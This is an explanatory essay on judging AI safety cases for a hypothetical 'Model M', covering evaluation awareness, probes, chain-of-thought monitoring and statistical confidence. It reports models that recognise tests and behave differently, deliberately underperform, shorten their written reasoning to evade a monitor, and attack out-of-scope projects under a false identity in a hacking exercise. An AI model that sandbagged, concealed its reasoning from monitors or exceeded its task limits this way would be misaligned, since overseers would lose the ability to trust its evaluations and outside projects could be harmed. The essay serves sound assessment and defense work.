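Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit on awareness, because a model that cannot tell the difference when asked is unlikely to notice it unprompted. But this assumes that models answer honestly, which nobody has tested. The records of real use also came from public sources and may not resemble any company's actual traffic. Every model found records written by Claude models more like real use, so the results depend partly on which model wrote the records. The scores therefore show that models can often spot a test when asked, but not how often they do so during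 a task.

Another approach is to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Models sometimes remark there that the situation looks like a test. OpenAI published findings of this kind by Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception. *Evaluation Awareness*, a third-party digest of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, describes a different method, in which Anthropic's researchers looked in the model's internal activity for signs that it recognised tests.

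| Model and setting | Sign of awareness | How often | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, over the course of training | Stated in its reasoning | Rose from 20% to 80% | Anthropic, cited by Li and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5, Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | Stated | 27.7% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, same tests and effort | Stated | 41.1% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, same tests, maximum effort | Stated | 50.6% | OpenAI |
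| GPT-6 Astra, simulated coding work | Stated | 9.6% | OpenAI |
| Claude Mythos Preview, behavioural tests | Internal activity | About 29% of transcripts | *Evaluation Awareness* |

The rows are not directly comparable because the tests and definitions differ, but stated awareness has mostly risen. Anthropic found significantly more of it in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models.

Models also state only some of their awareness of being tested. In the Mythos Preview figures, 6.8 percent of the model's turns showed clear internal signs of awareness, but only 0.3 percent of all turns both showed those signs and mentioned the awareness. Someone reading the output alone would have missed about 96 percent of the turns with internal signs. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a similar mismatch in six models with public weights. They trained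 a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the models' internal activity. At its best layer, the probe separated test prompts from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. Yet in at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers, a judge found no sign that the model thought it was in a test.

Heidari and colleagues report that the internal and written signals barely correlate, with a coefficient always below 0.19. This is weaker evidence of a disconnect than it seems, because when only about 5 percent of answers contain the written signal, even a perfect match could produce a correlation of only about 0.4. The probe may also respond partly to style, since grade-school maths problems and tests of honesty don't read like ordinary chats. In one model it worked best in the earliest layers and then fell to chance, which would fit that explanation.

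### Does awareness change what models do?

A model that recognises a test may still behave as it normally would. To find out whether recognition changes behaviour, researchers have suppressed models' internal signal of test awareness. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment of this kind that Anthropic ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In some cases, suppressing the signal made the model more likely to misbehave when testers gave it an opportunity.

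Other results point to a small effect. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five had a "compliance gap" above 1 percent. The gap is the difference in how often a model obeys requests depending on whether it thinks it is being observed. The paper also cites a finding that models are more sensitive to safety tests than to tests of ability. That is some comfort for M's developer, though a task that involves breaking into a server may look like both kinds of test. Anthropic described the effects of awareness on Claude Opus 4.8's behaviour as modest but worth watching.

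On this evidence, the bottom row of M's table describes current models poorly, and even the 50 percent in the middle row may be pessimistic. But the studies cover only particular models and behaviours. It is also not much reassurance that a model doesn't mention being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that knowledge of evaluations picked up in training may make a model behave more safely without its ever mentioning a test.

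Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The UK AI Security Institute put GPT-6 Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. OpenAI reports that in 60 of 499 attempts, Astra attacked open-source projects outside the exercise, for example by offering them malicious code under a false identity. When the instructions ruled out internet access more clearly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. If it attacks only targets it correctly believes are fake, the result overstates the danger. But models from other developers have wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them.

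This result also shows that a clean record on one test can carry over poorly to another. OpenAI separately tested Astra on extremely difficult hacking problems, with a shortcut planted in the surrounding system. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, made a substantial attack on the planted target 55.4 percent of the time, and Astra never did. Someone who had seen only that test might have concluded that Astra stays within the limits of its task.

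One remedy is to make the test more like deployment. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models and had Astra produce the next turn of each unaltered conversation, using simulated tools. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. The simulation was fairly realistic. When another model had to pick the real record out of a pair, it wrongly chose the simulated one 42.6 percent of the time, and guessing would give 50 percent. Even so, Astra remarked on being tested in 9.6 percent of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76 percent for the earlier models in the original tasks.

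### Hidden objectives and fragile assurance

Even a perfect imitation of deployment would show only what a model does, but some safety claims are about what it is disposed to do. A model with a hidden objective (a goal it pursues but conceals) might behave well for months because it has no opportunity to do otherwise. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, a position paper from May 2026 (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), argues that tests of behaviour can't rule this out. A model that hides a property during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had it, so the likelihood ratio, in the terms used for Model M, is 1.

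They accept behavioural tests for some claims. A test can show that a model has an ability, because one success is enough. Tests can also put bounds on how biased a model is, or on how it copes with specified kinds of input. In their view, tests are not enough to show that a model has no hidden objective or does not deceive.

Claim 2 about M doesn't fit neatly into these categories. It is a claim about ability, and Seth and Sankarapu accept that tests are often adequate for narrow limits on ability. But the claim is that M lacks an ability, so the test evidence for it depends on M not having held back, which is a matter of disposition. A developer that tests only for skills may therefore still have to answer the harder question about M's disposition.

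The argument is too strong if it means that good behaviour is no evidence at all. The ratio is exactly 1 only if a model with a hidden objective would hide it perfectly. If such a model might sometimes fail to hide it, every test a model passes is some evidence that it has no hidden objective. GPT-5.6 Sol did not conceal its willingness to attack the planted target, and behavioural tests caught it. The strength of the evidence depends mainly on how likely a model with a bad objective is to recognise tests well enough to conceal that objective. This becomes more likely as models improve, so a clean record from a newer model may be weaker evidence than the same record from an older one.

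Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim *fragile* if an independent party cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the structure of the evidence doesn't support the inference to the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. M's announcement is fragile on both counts, because outsiders can't rerun the tests and the log doesn't rule out that M held back.

They then ask whether laws and guidelines on AI rely on claims of this sort. They define an audit gap as the difference between the access to a model that an instrument's accepted evidence requires and the access that independent examiners can get. Their five-level scale of access runs from querying the model, through reading its documentation and seeing some of its internals, to holding the full weights and training data, and finally to a state's privileged access. For each of 21 instruments, they noted what it asks developers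 to do, what must be true of the model for that to make sense, what evidence it accepts and what access that evidence requires. They coded an instrument green if examiners can routinely check the claims, amber if they could do so partly or under special arrangements, and red if checking them would require access that no independent examiner has at scale.

Sixteen instruments are amber, three are red, and one, the UN resolution, has no code. Only Singapore's framework and its AI Verify testing toolkit received a partial green, because tests can settle most of the claims they cover, such as limits on bias. California's frontier AI law, SB-53, is red. It requires a report on catastrophic risk but no outside audit before release.

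The coding is less reliable than the colours suggest. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 rows against the original legal texts and relied on secondary sources for the rest. They also gave SB-53 and the relevant article of the EU's AI Act the same access level but coloured one red and the other amber, so the colours seem to depend on how demanding they think the underlying claims are, as well as on access. SB-53 doesn't explicitly require developers to show that their models lack hidden objectives, but Seth and Sankarapu infer that a meaningful report would have to. Their narrower argument is stronger. They say that when a law does depend on the absence of a hidden property, test results and documents are weak evidence of that absence, and regulators should say so.

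### Independent lines of evidence

Defenders of behavioural testing reply that no single test has to be conclusive, because safety cases combine many. Aviation regulators don't demand certainty from any one test either. If the sources of evidence are independent, the assessor can multiply their likelihood ratios, so three test batteries with a ratio of 10 each would give a combined ratio of 1,000.

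If checks are independent, a dangerous model has to get past each one separately. Three teams that write different hacking exercises probably won't overlook the same skill. But if M recognises exercises as exercises, it will pass all three for the same reason. Seth and Sankarapu add that physics limits how an aircraft can fail, while AI developers have no such limits to work with.

A useful extra check on M must therefore still work when M is holding back. In the middle row, a clean test left a 5.8 percent chance that M has the ability. A further check might catch half of all models that hold back and give a false alarm for 1 percent of the rest. If M passed it, that chance would fall to about 3.3 percent, a much bigger improvement than a thousand more batteries of hacking tasks could provide.

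Developers can estimate how well such a check works by trying it on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately build with known secrets. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes one trained to add a particular kind of label to its code during tests but not in deployment. Steering its internal activity towards deployment made it add the label less often during tests. Trying checks on model organisms is the closest anyone can get to measuring the denominator of the likelihood ratio directly, although a model trained to hide something may be easier to catch than one that learned to do so by itself.

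### Looking inside the model

Evidence from a model's internals is the most promising check of this kind, because it doesn't depend on what the model reveals in its outputs. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment by Marks and colleagues in which teams competed to discover a hidden objective that other researchers had trained into a model. The teams with tools for examining the model's internals did much better than a team without access to the training data. As described, though, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the tools from the effect of the data.

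They also cite a study in which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes to distinguish honest answers from strategically deceptive ones. The probes scored an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999 and caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. If a probe had a 95 percent chance of catching M holding back, and the same false alarm rate, a clean result would cut M's 5.8 percent to 0.8 percent.

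M's developer couldn't simply apply that figure to M. It comes from particular kinds of deception in particular models, and a model that fails a hacking task on purpose may not resemble them internally. The results of Heidari and colleagues are a reason for caution, since the same kind of probe did well at some layers of a model and worse than chance at others. Other researchers have found that sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for breaking internal activity into meaningful features, often do worse than simple probes. And a developer that knew which probe an assessor would use could train its model to pass it.

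Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge these problems and propose combining three kinds of internal evidence for each claim. A probe would have to predict the relevant behaviour with an AUROC of at least 0.95. Researchers would then alter the parts of the model they had identified to check whether those parts affect the behaviour. Finally, they would compare the model before and after its safety training to see whether that training had produced the pattern. An independent examiner would repeat all this in a secure computing environment and publish the outcome, even if the attempt failed. They think probes are feasible now on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but the full set of checks remains an aspiration for the largest models, which cause the most concern.

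### Reading the chain of thought

The chain of thought is easier to use, because anyone at the developer can read it. If M wrote "I should fail this one so that they release me", a monitor would detect it. Until recently, such monitors worked well in tests. OpenAI told models to underperform on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught nearly every case with GPT-5.6 Sol, but fewer than 11 percent with GPT-6 Astra.

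If a monitor catches every model that holds back and M passes, the middle-row probability falls from 5.8 to 0.6 percent. If the monitor catches only 11 percent of such models, the probability falls only to 5.2 percent. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. OpenAI asked models to follow odd rules in their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. For reasoning of moderate length, Astra complied 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5. Astra also needs to write less. The UK AI Security Institute measured the difficulty, in working time, of the competition maths problems that models can solve without writing any reasoning. The result was 30.9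 minutes for Astra and 3.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, though the Institute cautioned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. When Astra was told only that someone was monitoring its reasoning, it did not hide its underperformance on the dangerous-knowledge questions. When OpenAI asked it to solve hard maths problems in secret while doing other work, a monitor that saw everything always noticed. So the chain of thought may still reveal a plan that takes a lot of working out. But deliberately failing a hacking task may take very little thought, so M's chain of thought might not reveal it.

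In another test, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack the planted target and told it that a monitor was reading only its reasoning. Astra then wrote much less reasoning, and some of its successful attacks involved no written reasoning at all. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught all of these attacks.

The weaker chain of thought also affects the evidence from OpenAI's 54,218 simulated coding tasks. OpenAI judged misbehaviour in these tasks by examining the chain of thought, so serious flags may have fallen from 73 to 34 partly because the monitor could detect less. This probably does not explain all of the improvement, because Astra also did better in simulated office work, where OpenAI counted harmful outcomes such as unauthorised purchases and leaked data. Astra's rate was 3.4 percent, compared with 18.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

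## How much confidence can be stated in numbers?

Numbers work well for reporting how often Model M succeeds at the stand-in tasks, which is the narrowest question about it. They work less well for the safety claim, because much of the doubt concerns the argument for it, and nobody has found a reliable way to measure how good an argument is.

### What 300 failures establish

Suppose M has the same chance, *p*, of completing a stand-in task on every attempt, and no attempt affects another. The probability that it fails 300 times in a row is then (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 300 times. For a success rate of 1 percent, that comes to

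$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$$

If M's success rate were 1 percent or higher, the testers would have had at least a 95 percent chance of seeing a success. They saw none, so a statistician would say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts without a success gives the approximate limit. A limit of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 attempts, and one in a million would take about three million.

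The 1 percent is part of the claim, and the 95 percent describes how far to trust the method behind it. The developer can accept a higher limit in exchange for more confidence, since the same log supports a limit of 1.5 percent with 99 percent confidence.

A rate below 1 percent may still be too high. A model that succeeds once in 200 attempts would show no successes in testing 22 percent of the time. If malicious customers made 10,000 attempts at similar tasks, it would succeed about 50 times.

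The limit also depends on the attempts being independent. If the specialists wrote 30 tasks and gave M ten tries at each, the tries at one task will tend to succeed or fail together. If they always do, the 300 attempts amount to only 30 independent results, and the limit rises from 1 percent to 9.5 percent. An outsider told only that there were "300 attempts" should ask how many different tasks there were.

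Even if M fails all 300 independent attempts at the stand-in tasks, that result alone puts no limit on its success rate against a hospital's network. Setting such a limit also requires knowing how closely the tasks resemble real attacks.

### From confidence today to a lifetime of use

The makers of an aircraft need to know how likely its software is to get through every flight it will ever make. Rushby uses a formula from two reliability researchers, Strigini and Povyakalo. Let *q* be the probability that the software has no faults, and let *f* be the chance that faulty software fails on any one use. Software without faults survives any number of uses. Faulty software survives *n* independent uses with probability (1 − *f*) to the power *n*. The overall chance of surviving *n* uses is therefore

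$$p(n) = q + (1-q)(1-f)^n$$

In M's case, the "fault" would be the ability to carry out a damaging attack, and a "use" would be a customer's attempt to make it do so. Take the assessor who started with a 90 percent chance that M lacks the ability. If an able M would succeed once in a thousand attempts, the chance of getting through 1,000 attempts without a damaging attack is

$$0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.937$$

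After 10,000 attempts the figure is about 0.900, and it never falls below that because there is a 90 percent chance that M cannot do the damage at all.

Engineers need this floor because they can't establish the required safety by testing. American aviation rules require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the life of all aircraft of one type. Rushby puts that lifetime at between a hundred million and a billion flights. Testing alone would take at least that many flights, whereas 90 percent confidence that the software is free of faults gives a 90 percent chance that it will cause no catastrophic failure over any number of flights.

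Ninety percent would still be a poor prospect for an airline, so the second half of the formula matters too. The difficulty is that nobody knows *f*. An engineer could assign probabilities to its possible values, but would struggle to justify them. Strigini and Povyakalo instead assume the worst, an approach that researchers call conservative Bayesian inference. Suppose the software has already survived *r* uses. The probability that it reaches *n* in total is

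$$\frac{q + (1-q)(1-f)^n}{q + (1-q)(1-f)^r}$$

A very large *f* is not the worst case, because the fault would already have shown itself. Nor is a very small one, because the fault would never matter. The worst value lies in between, where the fault has probably stayed hidden so far and will probably show up later. With *q* at 0.9, choosing the worst *f* each time gives these results:

| Failure-free uses so far, as a share of the planned total | Worst-case chance of reaching the total |
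|---|---|
| None | 0.900 |
| One hundredth | 0.905 |
| One tenth | 0.929 |
| Half | 0.974 |

Rushby reports that when *q* is above 0.9, the result is well above the floor once the earlier uses exceed a tenth of the total. When *q* is exactly 0.9 and the earlier uses are exactly a tenth, the gain is modest. His larger point is that experience accumulates in stages, with test flights supporting confidence in the first months of service, and those months supporting confidence in the years after that.

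M's developer could copy this by releasing the model to a few thousand customers before opening it to everyone. But the formula assumes that later uses resemble earlier ones and that somebody notices every failure. A new prompting trick posted on a forum could suddenly raise *f*, and a break-in that nobody detects would be counted as a safe use.

The developer also needs a source for *q*. For aircraft, Rushby suggests a separate argument from experience, since no civil aircraft has suffered a catastrophic failure attributed to software that met the top level of the industry's software standard. That level lists 71 objectives and the lowest of the four levels lists 26, but he finds it hard to say how much confidence an engineer loses by dropping an objective. AI developers have no comparable standard or record, so 0.9 for M is only somebody's judgement.

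### When the argument itself is wrong

Suppose M's developer goes further and calculates that the risk of a catastrophe is one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a figure like this is the probability of catastrophe *if the argument for it is sound*. The reader wants the probability of catastrophe, full stop. Writing *X* for the catastrophe and *A* for a sound argument, the two are related by

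$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and that the risk is one in a hundred if it does. The second term is then one in 100,000, which is ten thousand times the developer's figure. Ord and colleagues assume a lower risk of one in a thousand if the argument is flawed, and still get a total of just over one in a million. In both cases nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility of a mistake, so calculating the one in a billion more precisely would be wasted effort.

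A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if all papers got as much scrutiny as those in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors in about 11 percent of the statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying.

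They divide the possible mistakes into three kinds: an inadequate theory, an inadequate model of the particular situation, and a wrong calculation. M's safety case could fail in any of these ways. The theory is that every damaging attack needs a skill on the list, the model is the set of stand-in tasks, and the calculation includes the marking script. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through a calculation mistake, because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric.

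When a developer claims a risk of 30 percent, an unknown flaw in its argument could as easily mean that the risk is overstated as understated. But when the claimed risk is one in a billion, the true risk can be only slightly lower but could be much higher. Correcting for such flaws also matters only for extreme claims, since a small chance of error hardly changes an estimate of 10 percent.

The weakest part of the calculation is the risk if the argument is flawed. An assessor would then have to rely on what they believed beforehand, which may be very little for a new kind of AI model. The formula can still show how low that risk must be to meet a given limit. Buhl and colleagues gave an illustrative limit of one in ten million per year. If the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the developer can meet that limit only if the risk given a flaw is below one in 10,000 per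 year. Few people could defend such a figure for a situation in which their reasoning is assumed to be wrong.

### How doubt adds up

A safety case has many premises, and a little doubt about each can become a lot of doubt about the whole. If a case has twenty premises, each with a 99 percent chance of being true, and they are independent, the chance that all twenty are true is

$$0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$$

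If the premises are not independent, the chance that all twenty are true could be as low as 0.80. Rushby cites a theorem of probability logic that the doubt about a conclusion is never more than the sum of the doubts about the premises that together imply it. Twenty doubts of 1 percent add up to 20 percent. The worst case arises when no two premises are ever false at the same time. At the other extreme, if the premises are always either all true or all false, the chance that all are true is 0.99.

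M's developer has eight assumptions to defend. At 95 percent confidence in each, the chance that all of them hold is 66 percent if they are independent, and could be as low as 60 percent if they are not. To guarantee 95 percent overall, the developer would need about 99.4 percent confidence in each.

These figures are estimates of how likely the argument is to be sound. The claim itself may be more likely to be true, because M could lack hacking skills even if the developer's list of skills is incomplete. But a developer who relies on that kind of luck is no longer relying on the safety case.

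One remedy is to add a second argument for the same claim. Suppose the developer adds a month-long trial in which outside specialists try to get an attack out of M. If the arguments from the stand-in tests and the trial each have a 10 percent chance of failing and are independent, the chance that both fail is only 1 percent. But both assume that M doesn't hold back. If there is a 5 percent chance that it does, and this accounts for part of each argument's 10 percent, the chance that both fail is 5.3 percent. A third trial with the same weakness would lower this to just over 5 percent, and further trials could not bring it below 5 percent.

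A filter that blocks hacking requests doesn't depend on that assumption, because it works the same way whether or not M is hiding an ability. If the filter has a 10 percent chance of failing for unrelated reasons, the combined doubt drops to about half a percent.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to judge in advance how much a second piece of evidence will add. It adds most when it would be surprising given only the first piece, but expected if the claim is also true. A clean result from a check that often finds problems in models like M would therefore add more than a second clean result from the same tasks, which would be unsurprising after the first.

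### Putting numbers on a cyber safety case

Barrett and colleagues tried these methods on a published template, much like M's argument, for showing that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They followed Assurance 2.0, Robin Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and challenging assurance cases. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), Bloomfield and Rushby combine probabilities upwards through the argument, but only after someone has checked that the argument is logically sound.

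Barrett and colleagues worked through the part that deals with new kinds of attack, which no test can cover in advance. In their expanded version, the developer claims that it would detect such an attack and take the model offline within seven days. It would need one day to notice the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to switch the model off. Each step has its own evidence and a statement of why that evidence is relevant. Together with a statement that the steps follow one another without delay, this makes seven elements.

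Multiplying invented but plausible confidence levels of 60 to 90 percent for each element gave about 17 percent confidence in the claim. The doubts about the elements added up to more than 100 percent, so the guaranteed minimum confidence was zero. Reaching 95 percent for the claim would require about 99.3 percent for every element. The claim was one small part of a much larger case, and even 95 percent would be too low for the most serious harms.

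Barrett and colleagues next had to get the numbers. Some were easy, such as how confident to be that M scored below a given level on a given test. Others depended on predictions, such as whether executives would switch off a profitable product within a day. For these, they adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own. Their experts were 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, a small language model, each playing a role such as economist or policy analyst. The copies answered for up to five rounds, stopping early if their estimates were close together.

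They first tested the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that were settled after the model's training data ended. The panel's probabilities matched the frequency of events better than the site's human forecasts did. They then asked the panel how likely eight objections to the cyber template were to prove correct. Seven objections received probabilities between 62 and 73 percent, including the objections that cyber risks may outpace monitoring, that developers have reasons to avoid a shutdown, and that combined test scores miss real abilities. The eighth, that models scheme to evade fine-tuning, received 19 percent.

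If the objections were independent, those figures would put the chance that none of them is correct at about one in 3,700. This shows how far a template is from a finished argument, but it isn't a forecast about a real safety case, because Barrett and colleagues would expect a developer to deal with most of the objections before release.

Repeating the exercise ten times changed the answers by only a few percentage points, which Barrett and colleagues count as an advantage over human experts. But the 50 experts were copies of one model with the same training data, so their agreement is weak evidence that they were right. M's repeated tests have the same problem. The forecasting questions also did not closely resemble the objections, since people can later look up the answer to a Metaculus question.

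They also suggested how a developer with limited staff should decide which objections to investigate first. Objections that threaten the logic of the argument come first, followed by those that would force the biggest changes to the system or the case. The developer ranks the rest by a score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{chance the objection is correct} + \text{gain in confidence if it is refuted}}{\text{effort needed to settle it}}$$

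The developer can give each quantity a weight, but in the example all the weights are 1. One objection is that new kinds of attack have gone unnoticed for weeks in the past. This objection has a 75 percent chance of being correct, and refuting it would raise confidence in the claim by 8 percentage points. Its effort is rated 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it scores 1.38. The other objection, that managers under pressure might ignore the shutdown procedure, scores 0.85, so the team should investigate the first one.

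The order is sensible, but the gain in confidence has almost no effect on it. Without that term, the scores would be 1.25 and 0.81. Barrett and colleagues notice the difference in scale and recommend that developers test different weights. The formula also adds the chance that an objection is correct to the benefit of finding that it is wrong, and the sum is hard to interpret. A developer could instead use the chance that an objection is correct to decide how urgently to investigate it, and the gain in confidence to decide which reassurance is worth seeking.

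Barrett and colleagues agree with Bloomfield and Rushby that the totals mean little by themselves and are better for comparing versions of an argument. They also noticed that a more thorough case can score worse, because every added claim adds some doubt. Assurance 2.0 lets an assessor correct for this by adjusting the figures by hand, but then the result depends on the assessor's judgement again. Practitioners seem to share these reservations. In interviews that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 people who work with assurance cases had a negative view of such methods, and one had a positive view.

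### Twelve methods that gave implausible answers

Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, who work on assurance at NASA, gave the strongest evidence against putting a number on a whole case. They took 12 published methods for quantifying confidence in an assurance argument and changed details in the original examples. According to Rushby, all 12 could produce implausible results. *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases* (Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina, 2021) describes the result slightly more narrowly, as covering every method whose examples Graydon and Holloway could reproduce.

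Nešić and colleagues attribute the failures to several causes. None of the methods defined what it meant for a claim to be true or for evidence to support it, so the experts who supplied the numbers may have been answering different questions. The methods also set no conditions that a case had to meet before the calculation, so contradictions and gaps in the argument carried over into the result.

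Other failures came from the mathematics. Five of the methods used Bayesian networks, diagrams that connect claims by conditional probabilities. For each claim, an expert has to estimate how likely it is when all its premises are true and when some of them are false. The second estimate is very hard to make, and it can leave confidence in the claim high even when a crucial premise is known to be false.

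This can happen with M. If the assessor learns that the marking script was broken and the log is worthless, the chance that M lacks the ability falls back to the starting figure of 90 percent. That may be a reasonable belief about M, but it would be an absurd grade for the safety case, which now provides no support.

Measures of support avoid this confusion. Rushby recommends one from John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim, which uses the same two probabilities as the likelihood ratio but puts them on a scale from −1 to 1:

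$$\frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{claim true}) - P(\text{result} \mid \text{claim false})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{claim true}) + P(\text{result} \mid \text{claim false})}$$

M's clean result scores 0.82 if a capable M would always try its best, 0.29 if it would hold back half the time, and 0 if it would always hold back. These scores don't depend on the starting figure of 90 percent. Rushby accepts that credible values for such formulas are hard to find, and expects skilled judgement to settle most cases. He sees the calculations as practice that improves that judgement.

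Nešić and colleagues think a better method can overcome the criticism. They define the terms formally, require a case to meet conditions before any calculation, and calculate only a lower limit for belief in a claim, so nobody has to estimate how likely the claim is when its premises are false. Their method gave the values they expected on Graydon and Holloway's modified examples. That removes the known faults, but they knew the tests in advance, and the results still depend on the numbers people enter.

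### Doing without a single number

Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, object that a number doesn't show how anyone arrived at it. A 0.9 from ten years of records and a 0.9 from a hunch look the same once they are in a formula. Hafver and colleagues would mark a claim "true" or "false" only if the knowledge behind it is strong, and "uncertain" otherwise.

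They set four criteria for strong knowledge. The evidence must point consistently one way, even after someone has actively looked for evidence against it. Its interpretation must be uncontroversial. Its source must be trustworthy and free of conflicts of interest, or another party must have verified the evidence. The methods must be recognised and correctly applied, or independent experts must have approved them. M's 300 failures would not meet the third criterion, because the developer ran the tests and wants to sell the product, so the claim would stay uncertain until someone else had verified them.

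If a claim fails these criteria, the developer may still treat it as an assumption, as long as someone can enforce it or would notice and respond if it stopped being true. For example, M's developer could assume that customers use the same model the testers examined.

Hafver and colleagues then combine the labels. A conclusion takes the label of the claims beneath it if the justification for that step of the argument is true, and is uncertain otherwise. Their example is a machine-learning tool that finds cracks in photographs of a structure. In tests, it matched human experts who looked at the same photographs. But experts might find more cracks when they inspect the structure in person, and nobody had strong knowledge about whether they would. The justification for using photographs in place of a physical inspection was therefore uncertain, and so was the claim that the tool is as good as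 one.

The method would rightly treat M's stand-in tasks the same way. But it has only one grade of uncertainty, so a case with one minor gap gets the same label as a case with twenty serious ones. It also hides how doubt accumulates. Twenty claims that each deserve 99 percent confidence would all count as true, and so would the conclusion, although the chance that all twenty are true might be only 80 percent. Hafver and colleagues show how to turn their rule into probabilities but advise against it, because the result would look more precise than the knowledge behind it justifies. They have not yet tried the method on real cases.

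An interval keeps some of the information that a single label loses. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, illustrates this with a die. You have seen three of its six sides, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star might be one in three, judging by those sides. But you know only that it is between one in six and four in six. Lohn calls the lower figure the *belief* in a star and the higher one its *plausibility*. The gap between them measures ignorance, and it shrinks as you see more sides.

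Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 60 percent chance that M's 300 failures are a sound guide to its abilities, and that otherwise they are not evidence either way. The claim that M lacks the ability then has a belief of 0.6 and a plausibility of 1, since no evidence points the other way. The claim that M has the ability has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.4. If a developer reported only "60 percent", readers would have to guess whether the other 40 percent was evidence of danger or a lack of evidence. Lohn makes the same point about forecasts of AI catastrophe, where an expert who says 25 percent may have strong evidence on both sides or almost none on either.

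Combining intervals can give unreasonable results. Belief and plausibility come from Dempster–Shafer theory, which also supplied the mathematics for several of the methods that Graydon and Holloway examined. Its standard rule multiplies the weights that two sources give to each pair of possibilities, discards the pairs that contradict each other and scales up the rest to total 100 percent. Suppose one assessor is 99 percent sure that M lacks the skills, and another is 99 percent sure that it has them but found the tasks too hard. Each gives the remaining 1 percent to the possibility that M was holding back. Because this is the only possibility to which both give any weight, the rule assigns it 100 percent, even though both assessors thought it very unlikely.

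A regulator can avoid this by keeping the answers separate. Lohn suggests also asking experts how strong the evidence is that the harm will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't. If the two assessors answered these questions for M, the regulator would see that they disagree about whether the tasks were too hard, and could ask for easier ones.

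## How does a safety case deal with the ways it could be wrong?

A developer can use numbers to record how much doubt remains about a safety case, but also has to identify the doubts and decide when to stop looking for more. Engineers identify them by searching for defeaters, which are reasons the case might be wrong. The strictest rule for when to stop is Rushby's indefeasibility criterion, which requires that nobody can imagine new information that would overturn the case.

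### The indefeasibility criterion

The criterion comes from philosophers who tried to repair the definition of knowledge after Gettier. Between 1969 and 1974, Keith Lehrer, Peter Klein and others developed the idea that a justified true belief is knowledge only if it has no defeaters. In Alice's case, the defeater is that the clock has stopped. Rushby borrowed the idea for engineering, but dropped the requirement that the belief be true and kept only the requirement that nothing would defeat its justification.

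A safety case needs a valid argument, meaning one whose conclusion follows if its premises are true, and enough evidence to make the premises credible. M's case could have both if the developer words each step so that the claims below it guarantee the claim above, and if the log of 300 failures is complete and accurate. But if nobody has considered that M might recognise the tasks as tests, the case can still fail as soon as somebody raises the possibility. Rushby therefore calls a case sound only if its argument is valid, its evidence crosses a threshold of credibility, and it has no undefeated defeaters that anyone can think of.

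That last condition does not require perfect evidence. Tests only sample what a system can do, a weakness Rushby calls graduated defeat. He thinks developers need only manage it, by running more tests or adding another kind of evidence. But they have to eliminate what he calls noetic defeaters, which are errors or gaps that make the evidence worthless, such as testing different software from the version on sale.

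Stopping M's test at 300 attempts when 3,000 were possible is a graduated weakness, and a broken marking script is a noetic defeater. Evaluation awareness doesn't fit neatly into either category. It may make the log worthless or only weak evidence, depending on how often M would hold back if it could do the task, and the developer doesn't know how often that is.

### Can any case meet the criterion?

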